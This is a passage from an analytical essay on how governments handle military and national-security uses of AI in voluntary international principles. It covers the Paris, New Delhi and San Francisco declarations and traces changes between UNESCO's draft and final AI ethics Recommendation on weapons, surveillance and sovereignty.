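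Evidence from environmental treaties is mixed. Spilker and Koubi examined how 162 countries responded to 220 agreements between 1950 and 2000 and found that "hard" treaties deter ratification. Constitutions that require a legislative supermajority also deter it, but voluntary principles avoid that obstacle. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, including Spilker and Koubi, examined the components of depth separately. They found that specific obligations reduce participation, monitoring and enforcement don't, and offers of assistance increase it. If AI texts work similarly, governments might have refused a detailed list of forbidden military uses but accepted a general paragraph with a duty to report.

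UN votes also suggest that most states do not reject a text just because it covers security. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a second resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution was shallow, and its main decision was to hold three days of informal exchanges. The opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel, which shows a weakness in the table. It counts every state equally, but losing a few signatures matters a great deal if they belong to the heaviest users of military AI.

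### Whether soft texts harden

The best-known precedent for non-binding principles becoming law is in human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 was not binding, but in 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted two covenants that turned most of it into treaty law. Parts of the OECD's AI principles have entered law faster. The definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act of 2024 closely follows the OECD's.

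But the same Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. If voluntary principles become binding law with their exemptions intact, that law will not cover security uses, however well it works elsewhere. Soft law can also obstruct hard law. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, argue that the two often work against each other, which earlier writers had largely overlooked. For instance, a government that dislikes a proposed treaty on surveillance could cite UNESCO's paragraph on the subject as proof that no treaty is necessary.

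### When the other rules are absent, secret or easy to withdraw

Leaving security to other rules works only if someone writes those rules. When governments adopted the OECD and UNESCO texts, UN talks on military AI dealt almost entirely with autonomous weapons. The General Assembly took up the wider subject only in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). UNODA's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, published that year, still compared possible places to govern military AI, including existing UN disarmament bodies, a new agency and forums outside the UN.

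National rules were patchy too. *G7-led Principles for Military AI Governance* (Jagtiani and Sabatino, 2024) found specific military AI strategies in only four G7 countries: Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The G7's 2023 AI principles contained no specific language on defence.

Defenders can reply that humanitarian law applied all along. That is a good answer for weapons used in war, but humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so it doesn't cover police, border guards or intelligence services in peacetime. Human rights law still binds them, but the expert group on autonomous weapons has concentrated on humanitarian law. Many states therefore welcomed UN consultations in New York in May 2025 as a chance to discuss uses such as law enforcement.

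The choice of forum also matters because a few determined states can hold up the expert group, which works by consensus, whereas the General Assembly can vote. In 2024 Australia opposed both a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and a parallel process to negotiate one, and wanted discussion to continue in the expert group, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024).

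Secrecy weakens the argument even where rules exist, because outsiders usually can't tell whether an Article 36 review was excellent or never happened. Unless inspectors have access, the public has to trust that the other rules are being followed.

Governments can abandon some forms of rule more easily than others. A state that wants to leave Additional Protocol I must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. A defence ministry can usually rewrite its own AI principles whenever it likes. Diplomatic support can disappear as quickly. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, after a change of administration.

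## The case for putting sovereignty and security first

Critics and defenders of security exemptions mostly agree that governments should endorse AI principles, but disagree about what the principles should cover. Governments that put sovereignty and security first are warier of the principles themselves. Some decline to sign, and others sign on the understanding that each state will interpret the text under its own law.

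The argument for declining to sign is that a government should not make a public promise it may have to break. It can't foresee what its armed forces and intelligence services will need AI for in five years. If the text later gets in their way, the government will have to either put its people at risk or break its promise. A promise that only honest governments keep also gives dishonest rivals an advantage. Few governments state the argument this neatly, and the best-known refusals fit it only in part.

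### The refusals in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the closing statement of the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025 with India as co-chair. The statement committed governments to an open, inclusive and ethical approach to AI. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* put the number of signatory countries at 60. The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* listed 57 countries plus the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission, which probably explains the BBC's total. China also signed, which the Associated Press found surprising in a report carried by Newsday (2025).

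The statement posed little threat to any country's military. In a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, the signatories saw a need for "global reflection" on subjects that included safety and respect for humanitarian and human rights law. Both governments that refused to sign already had duties under those bodies of law.

In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, a minister gave Britain's official explanation (Twycross, 2025). She wrote that the government agreed with much of the statement but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". The government was complaining that the text contained too little about security, the opposite of what a government worried about contradicting it later would have said.

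According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, the prime minister's office gave the broader reason that the text did not reflect British policy on opportunity or security. The office also denied following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. UKAI, a trade association, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners. Britain did sign separate agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability at the summit, so it had no general objection to voluntary texts.

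The United States gave no formal reasons, the Law Gazette noted, so most accounts rely on Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. His comments on security were mainly about what other countries do. He accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI to strengthen their military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities, according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* quotes his promise to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". In these remarks, he did not identify any sentence in the Paris statement that would have stopped the United States from defending itself.

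### Washington's objection to international control

American officials have since been much clearer about what they oppose. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that bodies including the UN, the OECD and the G20 had produced too many burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, some of them shaped by Chinese companies. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

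The White House's *National Security Strategy* (2025) sets out the general doctrine behind this. It criticizes earlier leaders for tying American policy to international institutions, many of which it describes as driven by a transnationalism that "explicitly seeks to dissolve individual state sovereignty". The strategy treats the protection of core national interests as the sole purpose of foreign policy. An official who accepts that has no reason to sign an ethics text for the sake of international solidarity.

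The US withdrawal from UNESCO is part of the same policy, although it had little to do with AI. The State Department announced it in July 2025, and it takes effect on 31 December 2026 because UNESCO's constitution sets the departure date at the end of the year after notice is given. The department objected to UNESCO's social and cultural causes, its focus on the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine as a member. The United States never voted for the AI Recommendation, so it has no endorsement to withdraw, but leaving ends its influence over how UNESCO follows up on the text or revises it.

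The Biden administration had a security reason for rejoining UNESCO in 2023. Its officials argued that US absence let China shape international standards for technology, including AI. People who put security first can therefore disagree about whether to belong to an institution, depending on whether they think it will limit their own country or its rival more.

The hostility to international bodies also has exceptions. In the same week as Kratsios's speech, President Trump proposed to the UN General Assembly an American-led effort to use AI to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons. Verification is among the most intrusive forms of international cooperation, but its purpose here would be to detect violations by other countries.

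### Why New Delhi was easier to sign

A year after Paris, both governments endorsed the declaration of the next summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including China and the EU, had endorsed it by 21 February 2026. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

He could say so and still endorse the text because it involved very little governance. It mostly expressed support for voluntary projects to spread access to AI, share research and train workers. The endorsing governments also affirmed respect for national sovereignty and praised voluntary, industry-led measures. A government that objects to control by international bodies could accept all of that without changing anything.

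During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, a coalition the United States had launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips and energy that AI depends on. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs it, said the two countries were affirming a pro-innovation approach to AI, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). Rejecting India's declaration in the same week would have been awkward for Washington, though this is an inference from the timing, since neither Washington nor London published a comparison of the two texts.

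Britain's signature is harder to explain. Britain objected in 2025 that the Paris statement had too little on global governance and national security, but the 2026 New Delhi declaration had hardly anything on either. If those were its real objections, they should have applied again. Perhaps ministers had decided that such texts matter less than they once thought, or perhaps the American position influenced Britain's decision in Paris more than Number 10 admitted.

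### Signing under one's own law

China signed in both Paris and New Delhi, and it protects its freedom of action in a different way. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, contains many ethical principles that UNESCO's members would recognise, including fairness, privacy and human control. It also strongly defends sovereignty. Under the initiative, companies that supply AI abroad should respect the host country's sovereignty and obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs or social order. The initiative also calls on states, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible with military AI. The action plan that China published in Shanghai in July 2025 lists respect for sovereignty among its basic principles, along with safety and fairness.

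Indian and Russian leaders both invoke sovereignty, for somewhat different reasons. In New Delhi, Narendra Modi made national sovereignty one of five parts of his vision for AI, and explained it mainly as a country's right to its own data. Vladimir Putin said in November 2025 that Russia must not depend on foreign language models, calling this a matter of sovereignty. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India and Russia, agreed in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 that global AI governance should have the UN at its centre and comply with each state's own laws.

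Many poorer countries hold the underlying principle too. In the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), the foreign ministers of the main group of developing countries reaffirmed national sovereignty and non-interference in states' internal affairs, though not specifically in relation to AI. These countries have decent reasons to care about sovereignty, since foreign companies build most of the AI systems their people use and rich countries wrote the OECD principles without them. A legislature that reads an international text in light of its own constitution may simply be doing its job, and it answers to voters who have no power to remove an OECD committee.

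Relying on national law is a problem when the government writes that law to suit its security services. UNESCO's members agreed that AI should not be used for mass surveillance. If each state reads that sentence under its own law, it rules out only surveillance that the state has already made illegal. A government could then authorise a system like the one the police run in Xinjiang and still claim to agree fully with UNESCO.

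Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. European governments have repeatedly objected when other states ratified human rights treaties with general reservations making them subject to national law, because such reservations leave unclear what the state has accepted. Neither safeguard applies to a voluntary text. The Chinese, Indian and Russian statements are also general positions on AI governance that do not list the paragraphs of UNESCO's or the G20's text they would override, so other governments have to guess which ones are affected.

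Russia, China and the United States have more in common on sovereignty than their rivalry suggests. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the text their presidents issued in Shenzhen on 19 November, describes state consent as "of paramount importance" and warns the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. The declaration doesn't mention AI, and consent is a weak argument against voluntary AI principles, because states choose whether to accept them and no court can enforce them.

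### The San Francisco Declaration

Governments of this kind do sign some international commitments on AI and security. On 15 November 2026, at a meeting of Pax Silica members, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Britain, Israel, Qatar, the UAE, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the State Department's text and press release at length.

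The ten signatory governments hold that economic security is fundamental to national security, and that the vigilance of all participants strengthens the security of each. They agree to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The governments also want stronger enforcement of national rules that keep both out of hostile hands, and propose five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of advanced AI.

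The declaration has no more legal force than the ethics texts. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) pointed out that it is political cooperation and creates no treaty-like duties. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that it does not specify how governments will carry it out or how legislatures and the public can judge the results. The State Department has announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of this Congress has approved or how much has been spent.

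So these governments will sign a voluntary, loosely monitored text about AI and national security when they like its contents. This declaration fairly clearly appeals to them because it aims to keep technology away from hostile outsiders, and the reported text puts no limit on what a signatory's own army, police or spies may do with AI. UNESCO, by contrast, asks governments in its Recommendation to restrain themselves.

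The declaration also weakens one argument for security exemptions, that defence is too sensitive or too technical for a broad international text. Ten governments agreed on a common framework for deciding which technologies confer a military or intelligence advantage, less than a year after their coalition began. But their interests were closely aligned, and it is easier to agree on shared definitions than on limits for one's own weapons. When governments tried to agree on such limits at a military AI summit in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China declined to endorse the result.

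Israel's representative, Erez Askal, who heads the AI directorate in the prime minister's office, described what the signatories were doing more generously, as "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). The idea is that a small country stays independent by sharing technology and supply chains with allies, because it can't produce everything alone. On this account, concern for sovereignty can lead a country to make commitments as well as avoid them.

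The declaration does not name China, but *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused its ten signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security. It predicted higher costs and slower innovation, and argued that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone. China's 2023 initiative had already condemned exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI.

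### Whether open refusal is more honest

Refusing has a clear advantage over signing and quietly exempting the security services, because the public knows that the government has not accepted the text and nobody relies on a promise that officials never meant to keep. A government that refuses also doesn't gain the good reputation that, according to the critics, lets an endorsing government escape pressure to reform.

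But a refusal to sign is informative only if the government explains it. The United States gave no reasons for its refusal in Paris, and Britain gave reasons that an expert on the subject could not match to the text. The missing signatures therefore did not show which uses of AI either government meant to keep free of the Paris principles. An explanation of position, or a dissenting paragraph like the American one at Osaka, would have been more informative. Britain could have accepted the many parts it agreed with and listed the security questions it considered unanswered.

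A government that declines a text because it may not keep it should also review the texts it has already accepted. The United States still adheres to the OECD's AI principles, which do not mention defence, and Britain voted for UNESCO's Recommendation in 2021. If either withdrew from those texts, or published a note on how far they apply to its security services, its claim to be declining new ones to protect the value of its word would be much more believable. Refusing only the latest statement looks more like a judgement about the politics of one summit.

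On honesty alone, a signature with a specific public exemption ranks first and a refusal with reasons ranks second. Both are better than a signature with an unstated exemption or one that depends on whatever national law permits. A refusal without reasons is hard to rank because it avoids a false promise but tells other governments almost nothing about what to expect.

### How far the argument about rivals reaches

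The fear that rivals will cheat is the most serious part of the case, but it doesn't apply to every principle. Take an invented example in which a promise to forgo some military use of AI leaves a state 3 units better off if its rival does the same and 4 units worse off if the rival doesn't. If p is the chance that the rival reciprocates, the expected gain is 3p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Without inspections, few defence ministries would be that confident in a rival, so it is reasonable for a state to refuse to make a promise like this.

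Other promises benefit the country that makes them, whatever its rival does. An army that tests its targeting software before using it will hit fewer of its own troops and fewer civilians, even if its enemy tests nothing. Officials might reply that an arms race leaves them too little time for testing. That is a fair point about how much testing to do, but a poor reason to refuse to promise any. A promise not to put one's own residents under mass surveillance has even less to do with rivals. If China had shown restraint in Xinjiang, the United States would have been no better able to threaten China. A government that cites foreign competition against every principle is therefore claiming more than the argument supports.

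### What other states pay

A refusal to sign can disadvantage the governments that do sign. If they restrain themselves, they do so without any assurance that the countries building the most capable systems will do the same. States that import their AI probably lose the most, because they could cite a shared text when asking a foreign supplier or its government awkward questions. But nobody has shown that the Paris signatories treated the statement differently because two governments refused to sign, and the statement contained few obligations that a refusal could have undermined.

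Refusing to sign may also harm the state that refuses. *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, argued that the decision risked the standing Britain had earned by hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. There is little sign of lasting harm, since Britain was again among the endorsers in New Delhi and was one of the ten founding signatories in San Francisco.

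Bringing back the countries that refused to sign the Paris statement may also mean accepting weaker commitments. The New Delhi declaration won more endorsements, including those of the United States and Britain, but its commitments were even weaker. Only the negotiating records could show whether the drafters weakened it to win American support.

Meanwhile, the United States has been getting governments to sign up to a different set of commitments. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a Pax Silica declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government that joined for chips and investment could find it harder to argue later for tougher AI rules, in security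 or any other area.

Governments have so far been able to join one camp without leaving the other. The EU signed in Paris, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that it also joined the supply chain coalition in June 2026. Like Japan and India, which also signed both, it evidently saw no contradiction between endorsing ethical principles and cooperating on security. This undercuts the idea that a government must reject the principles to keep its defences strong, at least while the principles require as little as they did in Paris.

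## What UNESCO's negotiators changed on weapons and surveillance

Each of the three views rests on an assumption about what governments meant to leave out of the principles they endorsed. The drafting papers for UNESCO's Recommendation provide a partial check. The experts who wrote the first draft listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises, and the word was gone by the time governments finished revising the text. But governments also added a sentence against mass surveillance that the experts had not proposed, and none of the 141 paragraphs contains an exemption for security.

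### From 24 experts to 193 governments

UNESCO's General Conference commissioned the text in November 2019, and in March 2020 the director-general appointed 24 independent experts to draft it. They had a first version after about six weeks. A public consultation over the summer drew more than 50,000 comments. The experts then revised the text, and UNESCO sent member states the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September.

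This was the governments' first formal chance to change the wording. Forty-eight members and two observers sent written comments, which UNESCO's staff worked into a new draft in January and February 2021. Members received the draft in March, according to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021).

The main account of the negotiation is UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). The rapporteur, the delegate who keeps the official record, was Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia. About 300 people took part online, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. The first session, from 26 to 30 April, covered only a small part of the text, so the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, arranged three weeks of informal consultations. In these, 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments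 to 108 paragraphs. The consultations could not make decisions, but the second formal session, from 21 to 25 June, approved most paragraphs as the consultations had left them.

The United States, no longer a member, attended only as an observer. The rapporteur mentions no American intervention, but we cannot infer from this whether the United States would have accepted the result had it been a member.

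All 193 members adopted the Recommendation, but only a quarter of them had submitted written comments on the experts' draft, and just over half had sent anyone to the formal sessions. The unanimous adoption is therefore weak evidence that every government had thought hard about mass surveillance.

The text hardly changed after June. Russia, China and some others raised further technical amendments at the General Conference in November, but the substance stayed the same, according to *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (総務省, 2022), a briefing by Japan's communications ministry.

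### The two texts compared

The table compares the September 2020 draft with UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June, the last day of negotiations. Paragraph numbers refer to the June text unless marked otherwise.

| Subject | September 2020 | June 2021 | When, and at whose request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope (1) | Ethical issues related to AI | The same, but only "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate" | Probably by the end of April 2021; requester unknown |
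| Issues that AI raises (2c) | Include "weaponization" | Include "security and policing" and "dual use", but not "weaponization" | Probably by the end of April 2021; requester unknown |
| Aims (5) | Make AI work for the good of humanity and prevent harm | Adds "stimulating the peaceful use of AI systems" | Probably by the end of April 2021; requester unknown |
| Choice of AI (26) | Humans make the final decision in matters of life and death | Extends this to decisions that are hard to reverse, and adds the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance | April to June 2021; requester unknown |
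| Human oversight (36) | Humans may cede control "in limited contexts" | Adds that, as a rule, they should not cede life and death decisions | Probably April to June 2021; requester unknown |
| How members apply the text (preamble) | No mention of voluntariness | "On a voluntary basis" | June 2021; Russia |
| Ethical impact assessments (53) | Those by public authorities should be open to the public | Open to the public "where appropriate" | Unknown |
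| Transparency requirements (70) | Law enforcement and security among the examples of high-risk fields | No examples | Unknown |
| Privacy safeguards (72) | No mention of surveillance | Should address "concerns such as surveillance" | Unknown |
| Personal data (73) | Rights of access and erasure | Access and erasure "except for certain circumstances in compliance with international law" | Unknown |
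| International legal framework (85 in September) | Members should develop one to encourage cooperation | No such paragraph | Unknown |

Most of the dates are inferences. When the informal consultations began in May, delegates worked from a list of amendments to the preamble and paragraphs 26 onwards. Earlier paragraphs had presumably reached their final form in April, apart from a few phrases in brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed. The changes to paragraphs 1, 2(c) and 5 therefore came either from the staff's revision of January and February or from the April session. Paragraph 2 had bracketed wording, but the dispute that UNESCO's rapporteur describes was over whether AI systems are "technological" or "socio-technological", and she mentions no argument about weapons.

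The changes to paragraph 26 are easier to date. The rights group GPD quoted the spring draft on 30 April, and the draft's sentence on life and death was still the one the experts had written in September. In August, GPD welcomed the reference to social scoring and mass surveillance as an addition to the final text. Negotiators must therefore have made both changes in the spring and early summer.

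### Weapons

The experts' draft referred to weapons only once, with the word "weaponization". The June text does not refer to weapons at all, or use the words "military", "defence" or "national security". This suggests, but does not prove, that governments cut weapons out.

The negotiators had less to cut than this suggests, because paragraph 2(c) lists issues without requiring any action on them, and the experts had not proposed any rule on weapons. The replacement terms are also wider in some respects. "Dual use" covers technology with both military and civilian uses, and "security and policing" adds the police, whom the September list did not mention. A government that wanted to keep its security services out of the text is unlikely to have agreed to list them as an ethical concern. Perhaps some members felt that weapons belonged in disarmament talks and settled for vaguer terms, but the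 rapporteur gives no reason for the change.

Limiting the text to UNESCO's mandate probably matters more, because a government can use that limit to argue that a whole subject lies outside the text. The experts had included no such limit. But the rapporteur records only one case of members relying on the mandate to keep out a security matter, when they refused Iran's request for language on economic sanctions. Nobody is on record as using it to keep out weapons, armies or intelligence agencies.

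The new aim of "peaceful use" is evidence on the other side. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), Angshuman Kaushik guessed that it referred to warfare, and the negotiating record makes that guess much more plausible. When a few members asked for more references to "peace, security and stability", others replied that the text already dealt with these matters, particularly in paragraph 5. That paragraph did not mention peace in September, so they must have meant the new sentence. At least some delegates therefore thought they had addressed international security, though only with eleven words about an aim.

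### Life and death decisions

The experts had asked for "final human determination" in life and death decisions. Governments kept the phrase and extended it to decisions whose effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse. A deportation or a long prison sentence would arguably qualify, so the change partly gave GPD what it had wanted in April. GPD still wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision may have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights.

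Governments also added a sentence to paragraph 36: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." It immediately follows a passage accepting that people may choose to rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy" and may cede control in limited contexts. "As a rule" implies exceptions, but the text does not list any. A navy whose ships fire automatically at incoming missiles could therefore claim that this use is an exception.

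The navy would have more trouble with paragraph 26, which requires a final human decision without any such qualifier. But the text does not define a final human determination. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target selected by software does, in a sense, make the final decision. Even armed forces that accepted that the Recommendation applied to them could probably comply with both paragraphs without changing much.

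### Mass surveillance

The wording on surveillance is blunter: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." It omits "as a rule" and makes no exception for national law or security. The sentence begins with "In particular" and follows the requirement for human decisions, which is awkward because banning a use is not an example of leaving the decision to a human. The negotiators seem to have agreed on the sentence before deciding where to put it.

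The sentence is weak because nobody defined its terms. A police force that scans every face in a railway station can deny that one station amounts to "mass" surveillance. An agency that collects the whole country's phone records can claim that its purpose is to catch terrorists and that surveillance is only the means. According to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman for the text, justified the sentence by saying that such technologies are invasive and infringe human rights, but she named no country or company that uses them. The newspaper called the sentence a ban, which is too strong for a "should not" in a voluntary text.

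Other paragraphs show more clearly that governments meant the text to cover the police. Member states that acquire AI for law enforcement should have oversight authorities monitor its social and economic impact. The experts had wanted public authorities to assess whether a system would breach human rights law, and governments added a call to prohibit the use of any system that would. The guidance is for "the public and private sectors", whereas the same passage in the September draft named only the private sector.

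Some of the other revisions gave security services more discretion. The experts had written that people "have the right to be aware" when a decision is based on an algorithm. During the consultations members agreed to stop calling this a right, so in the June text people "should be fully informed" instead. The exception for access to and erasure of personal data applies in "certain circumstances" that the text does not specify, and police files are an obvious candidate. An intelligence agency could easily cite the phrase "where appropriate" as a reason not to publish an impact assessment.

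Even so, the governments' text covers domestic surveillance more explicitly than the experts' draft did, which is evidence against the view that governments always use negotiations to exempt their security services from ethical commitments. However, states may give up little by agreeing to strong wording in a non-binding text, and the wording doesn't show whether they changed their behaviour afterwards.

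### Voluntariness, domestic law and sovereignty

Russia asked for the phrase "on a voluntary basis" when delegates reached the preamble, which they seem to have left until the end of the June session. Several members thought the point was obvious but accepted the words. Other states cared about it too, since GPD recalled that many had described the instrument as entirely voluntary during the talks. Delegates had probably already settled the sentence on mass surveillance in the informal consultations. The phrase covers every provision equally, and members had known from the start that a recommendation would not bind them, so it would go too far to read it as Russia's way out of that sentence in particular.

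The same preamble paragraph moved in the opposite direction on national law. The September draft had mentioned "constitutional practice" twice as a standard for how members apply the text. By June, negotiators had removed one mention and added a reference to international human rights law. Poland and Morocco asked the rapporteur to note their concern about the choice of "constitutional practice". They held that international law should comply with constitutions, a strong claim for sovereignty that the text does not adopt.

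Members had also refused Russia and Iran's request for a reference to domestic legislation on open data, partly because the text was non-binding. But they added, more ambiguously, that it was "understood that the legislation of each country will be respected". A government could quote that remark to argue that its own surveillance law comes first, although the delegates were discussing open data, where national law is more likely to protect people's privacy than to authorise spying on them.

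Russia and Iran failed again to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, this time from a paragraph on cultural diversity. The experts had asked governments to keep the actions of AI actors consistent with international human rights law while respecting local customs and religious traditions, but had not said which should come first. The later draft added "due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights", and the other members kept that phrase. Judging by this exchange, most of them would probably have resisted a general clause putting national law first.

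The negotiators were more divided over data. The experts had used the term "data sovereignty" for a state's power to regulate data produced in its territory or passing through it. Japan wanted to remove the term, arguing that it had no widely agreed definition and that UNESCO was not the place to negotiate one. Germany, Britain and Switzerland made similar arguments, while Brazil and other developing countries wanted to keep it, according to 総務省's *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告案の現状* (2021), an earlier briefing by the Japanese ministry. UNESCO's staff proposed a compromise that dropped the term and kept most of the idea. The June text reads "national sovereignty must be respected in the use of data", where the experts had written "should". States can regulate data produced in or passing through their territory, but they must comply with international law and respect the right to privacy, so the text does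 not give them a basis for reading all of it.

### Why members refused more on peace and security

The proposals for more references to "peace, security and stability" came up twice. In the informal consultations, members pointed to the passage on living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies" and to paragraph 5. In June, one member, whom the rapporteur does not name, wanted the opening lines of the preamble to highlight AI's effects on peace, security and stability. The majority replied that the next paragraph already mentioned "peace and security".

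That reply is weak. The next paragraph states UNESCO's constitutional purpose of contributing to peace and security through education, science and culture, without mentioning AI. The passage on peaceful societies is mostly about human solidarity, in language that draws on the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu, and does not mention AI in war.

Still, the refusal was not clearly a victory for security exemptions. The extra words could have helped a critic argue that the Recommendation covers armies, or just as easily helped a government justify surveillance in the name of stability. Both readings are possible because the rapporteur does not identify the sponsors' aims or the paragraphs they wanted to change in the consultations. Delegates were also short of time and had agreed to avoid matters that the text addressed elsewhere, which may fully explain the refusal.

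### The objections on record

Russia recorded the most objections. It reserved its position on UNESCO's methods for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems and countries' readiness for AI, and wanted both to be available only on request. It also thought the section on monitoring put too much weight on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job. Other members replied that UNESCO would work only with "interested Member States" anyway. Russia considered it premature to discuss developing AI norms before international ethical standards existed, disliked the term "gender diversity", and worried that leaving out "minority languages" would exclude some people from AI ethics education.

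Russia's broadest objection came last. It asked the rapporteur to record its reservation that it might have difficulty implementing "certain" parts of the text, which it did not identify. This is a reservation only in the diplomatic sense, and other governments cannot tell whether it covers surveillance, gender or open data.

Iran and Russia objected to the protection of whistle-blowers, saying that the provision would mean nothing in their countries because their laws did not distinguish whistle-blowers. The protection matters for security because leaks are one of the few ways the public learns what a secret agency does with AI. The other members kept the wording because some countries treat whistle-blowers as a threat.

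Iran also wanted states, as well as people, to be informed when an algorithm is behind a decision, "given their responsibilities for establishing security and stability at the national level". This is the only recorded objection based on a state's own security role, and in it Iran asked for governments to receive more information, not for an exemption. Iran's other complaints were mainly about sanctions, the authority of the UN Charter, and lists of outside documents on which it saw no consensus.

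Singapore objected to an open-ended duty to share code or datasets on grounds of privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. In a debate about which entitlements should count as rights, Singapore and Britain also said they would have preferred the privacy language of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects people from "arbitrary interference". The June text instead makes privacy a right that everyone must respect, protect and promote. The older wording would have suited an intelligence agency better, because an agency that spies under a warrant can say that its interference is not arbitrary. The rapporteur does not say that either country preferred it for that reason.

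Japan's recorded comment was about legal personality for AI systems, not security. The text rules out legal personality, and Japan wanted to leave the possibility open. The Japanese ministry also reports that Japan tried to add intellectual property to the interests that could justify less transparency, but failed to win consensus.

None of these objections is about military use. The rapporteur records no member asking for an exemption for its armed forces, intelligence services or police, or opposing the sentence on mass surveillance.

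### No express exemption

No paragraph in the text exempts security. Drafters often put savings clauses near the end, but the final third of this text covers gender, culture, education, the media, work and health (paragraphs 90 to 130), followed by monitoring, promotion and interpretation.

A defence ministry's lawyer would have to base an exemption on other provisions. Besides the mandate limit and the voluntary basis, the best option is paragraph 141, under which nothing in the text may prejudice "States' obligations or rights under international law", including the right to self-defence. But under the same paragraph, nothing in the text may be read as approval of acts contrary to human rights or human dignity, and the right to self-defence has never allowed states to ignore humanitarian law.

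The paragraph on transparency allows for a balance with "privacy, safety and security", but this is a weaker basis for a national security exemption than it first appears. The paragraph calls these "other principles", and the principle called "Safety and security" defines security risks as vulnerabilities to attack. On a strict reading, then, transparency is balanced against protecting AI systems from hackers. A government that invoked national security would be relying on the ordinary meaning of "security" rather than the text's own usage. The experts' draft already contained this balance, so governments did not insert it to protect their agencies.

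Paragraph 11 of the text sets a general test for limiting rights. Any limitation must have a lawful basis, be reasonable, necessary and proportionate, and be consistent with international law. The experts had written more loosely that trade-offs should take account of proportionality and legitimate purpose. A security service will be able to meet the paragraph 11 test in many cases, but it has to give reasons, which an exemption would not have required.

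### What the drafting record leaves out

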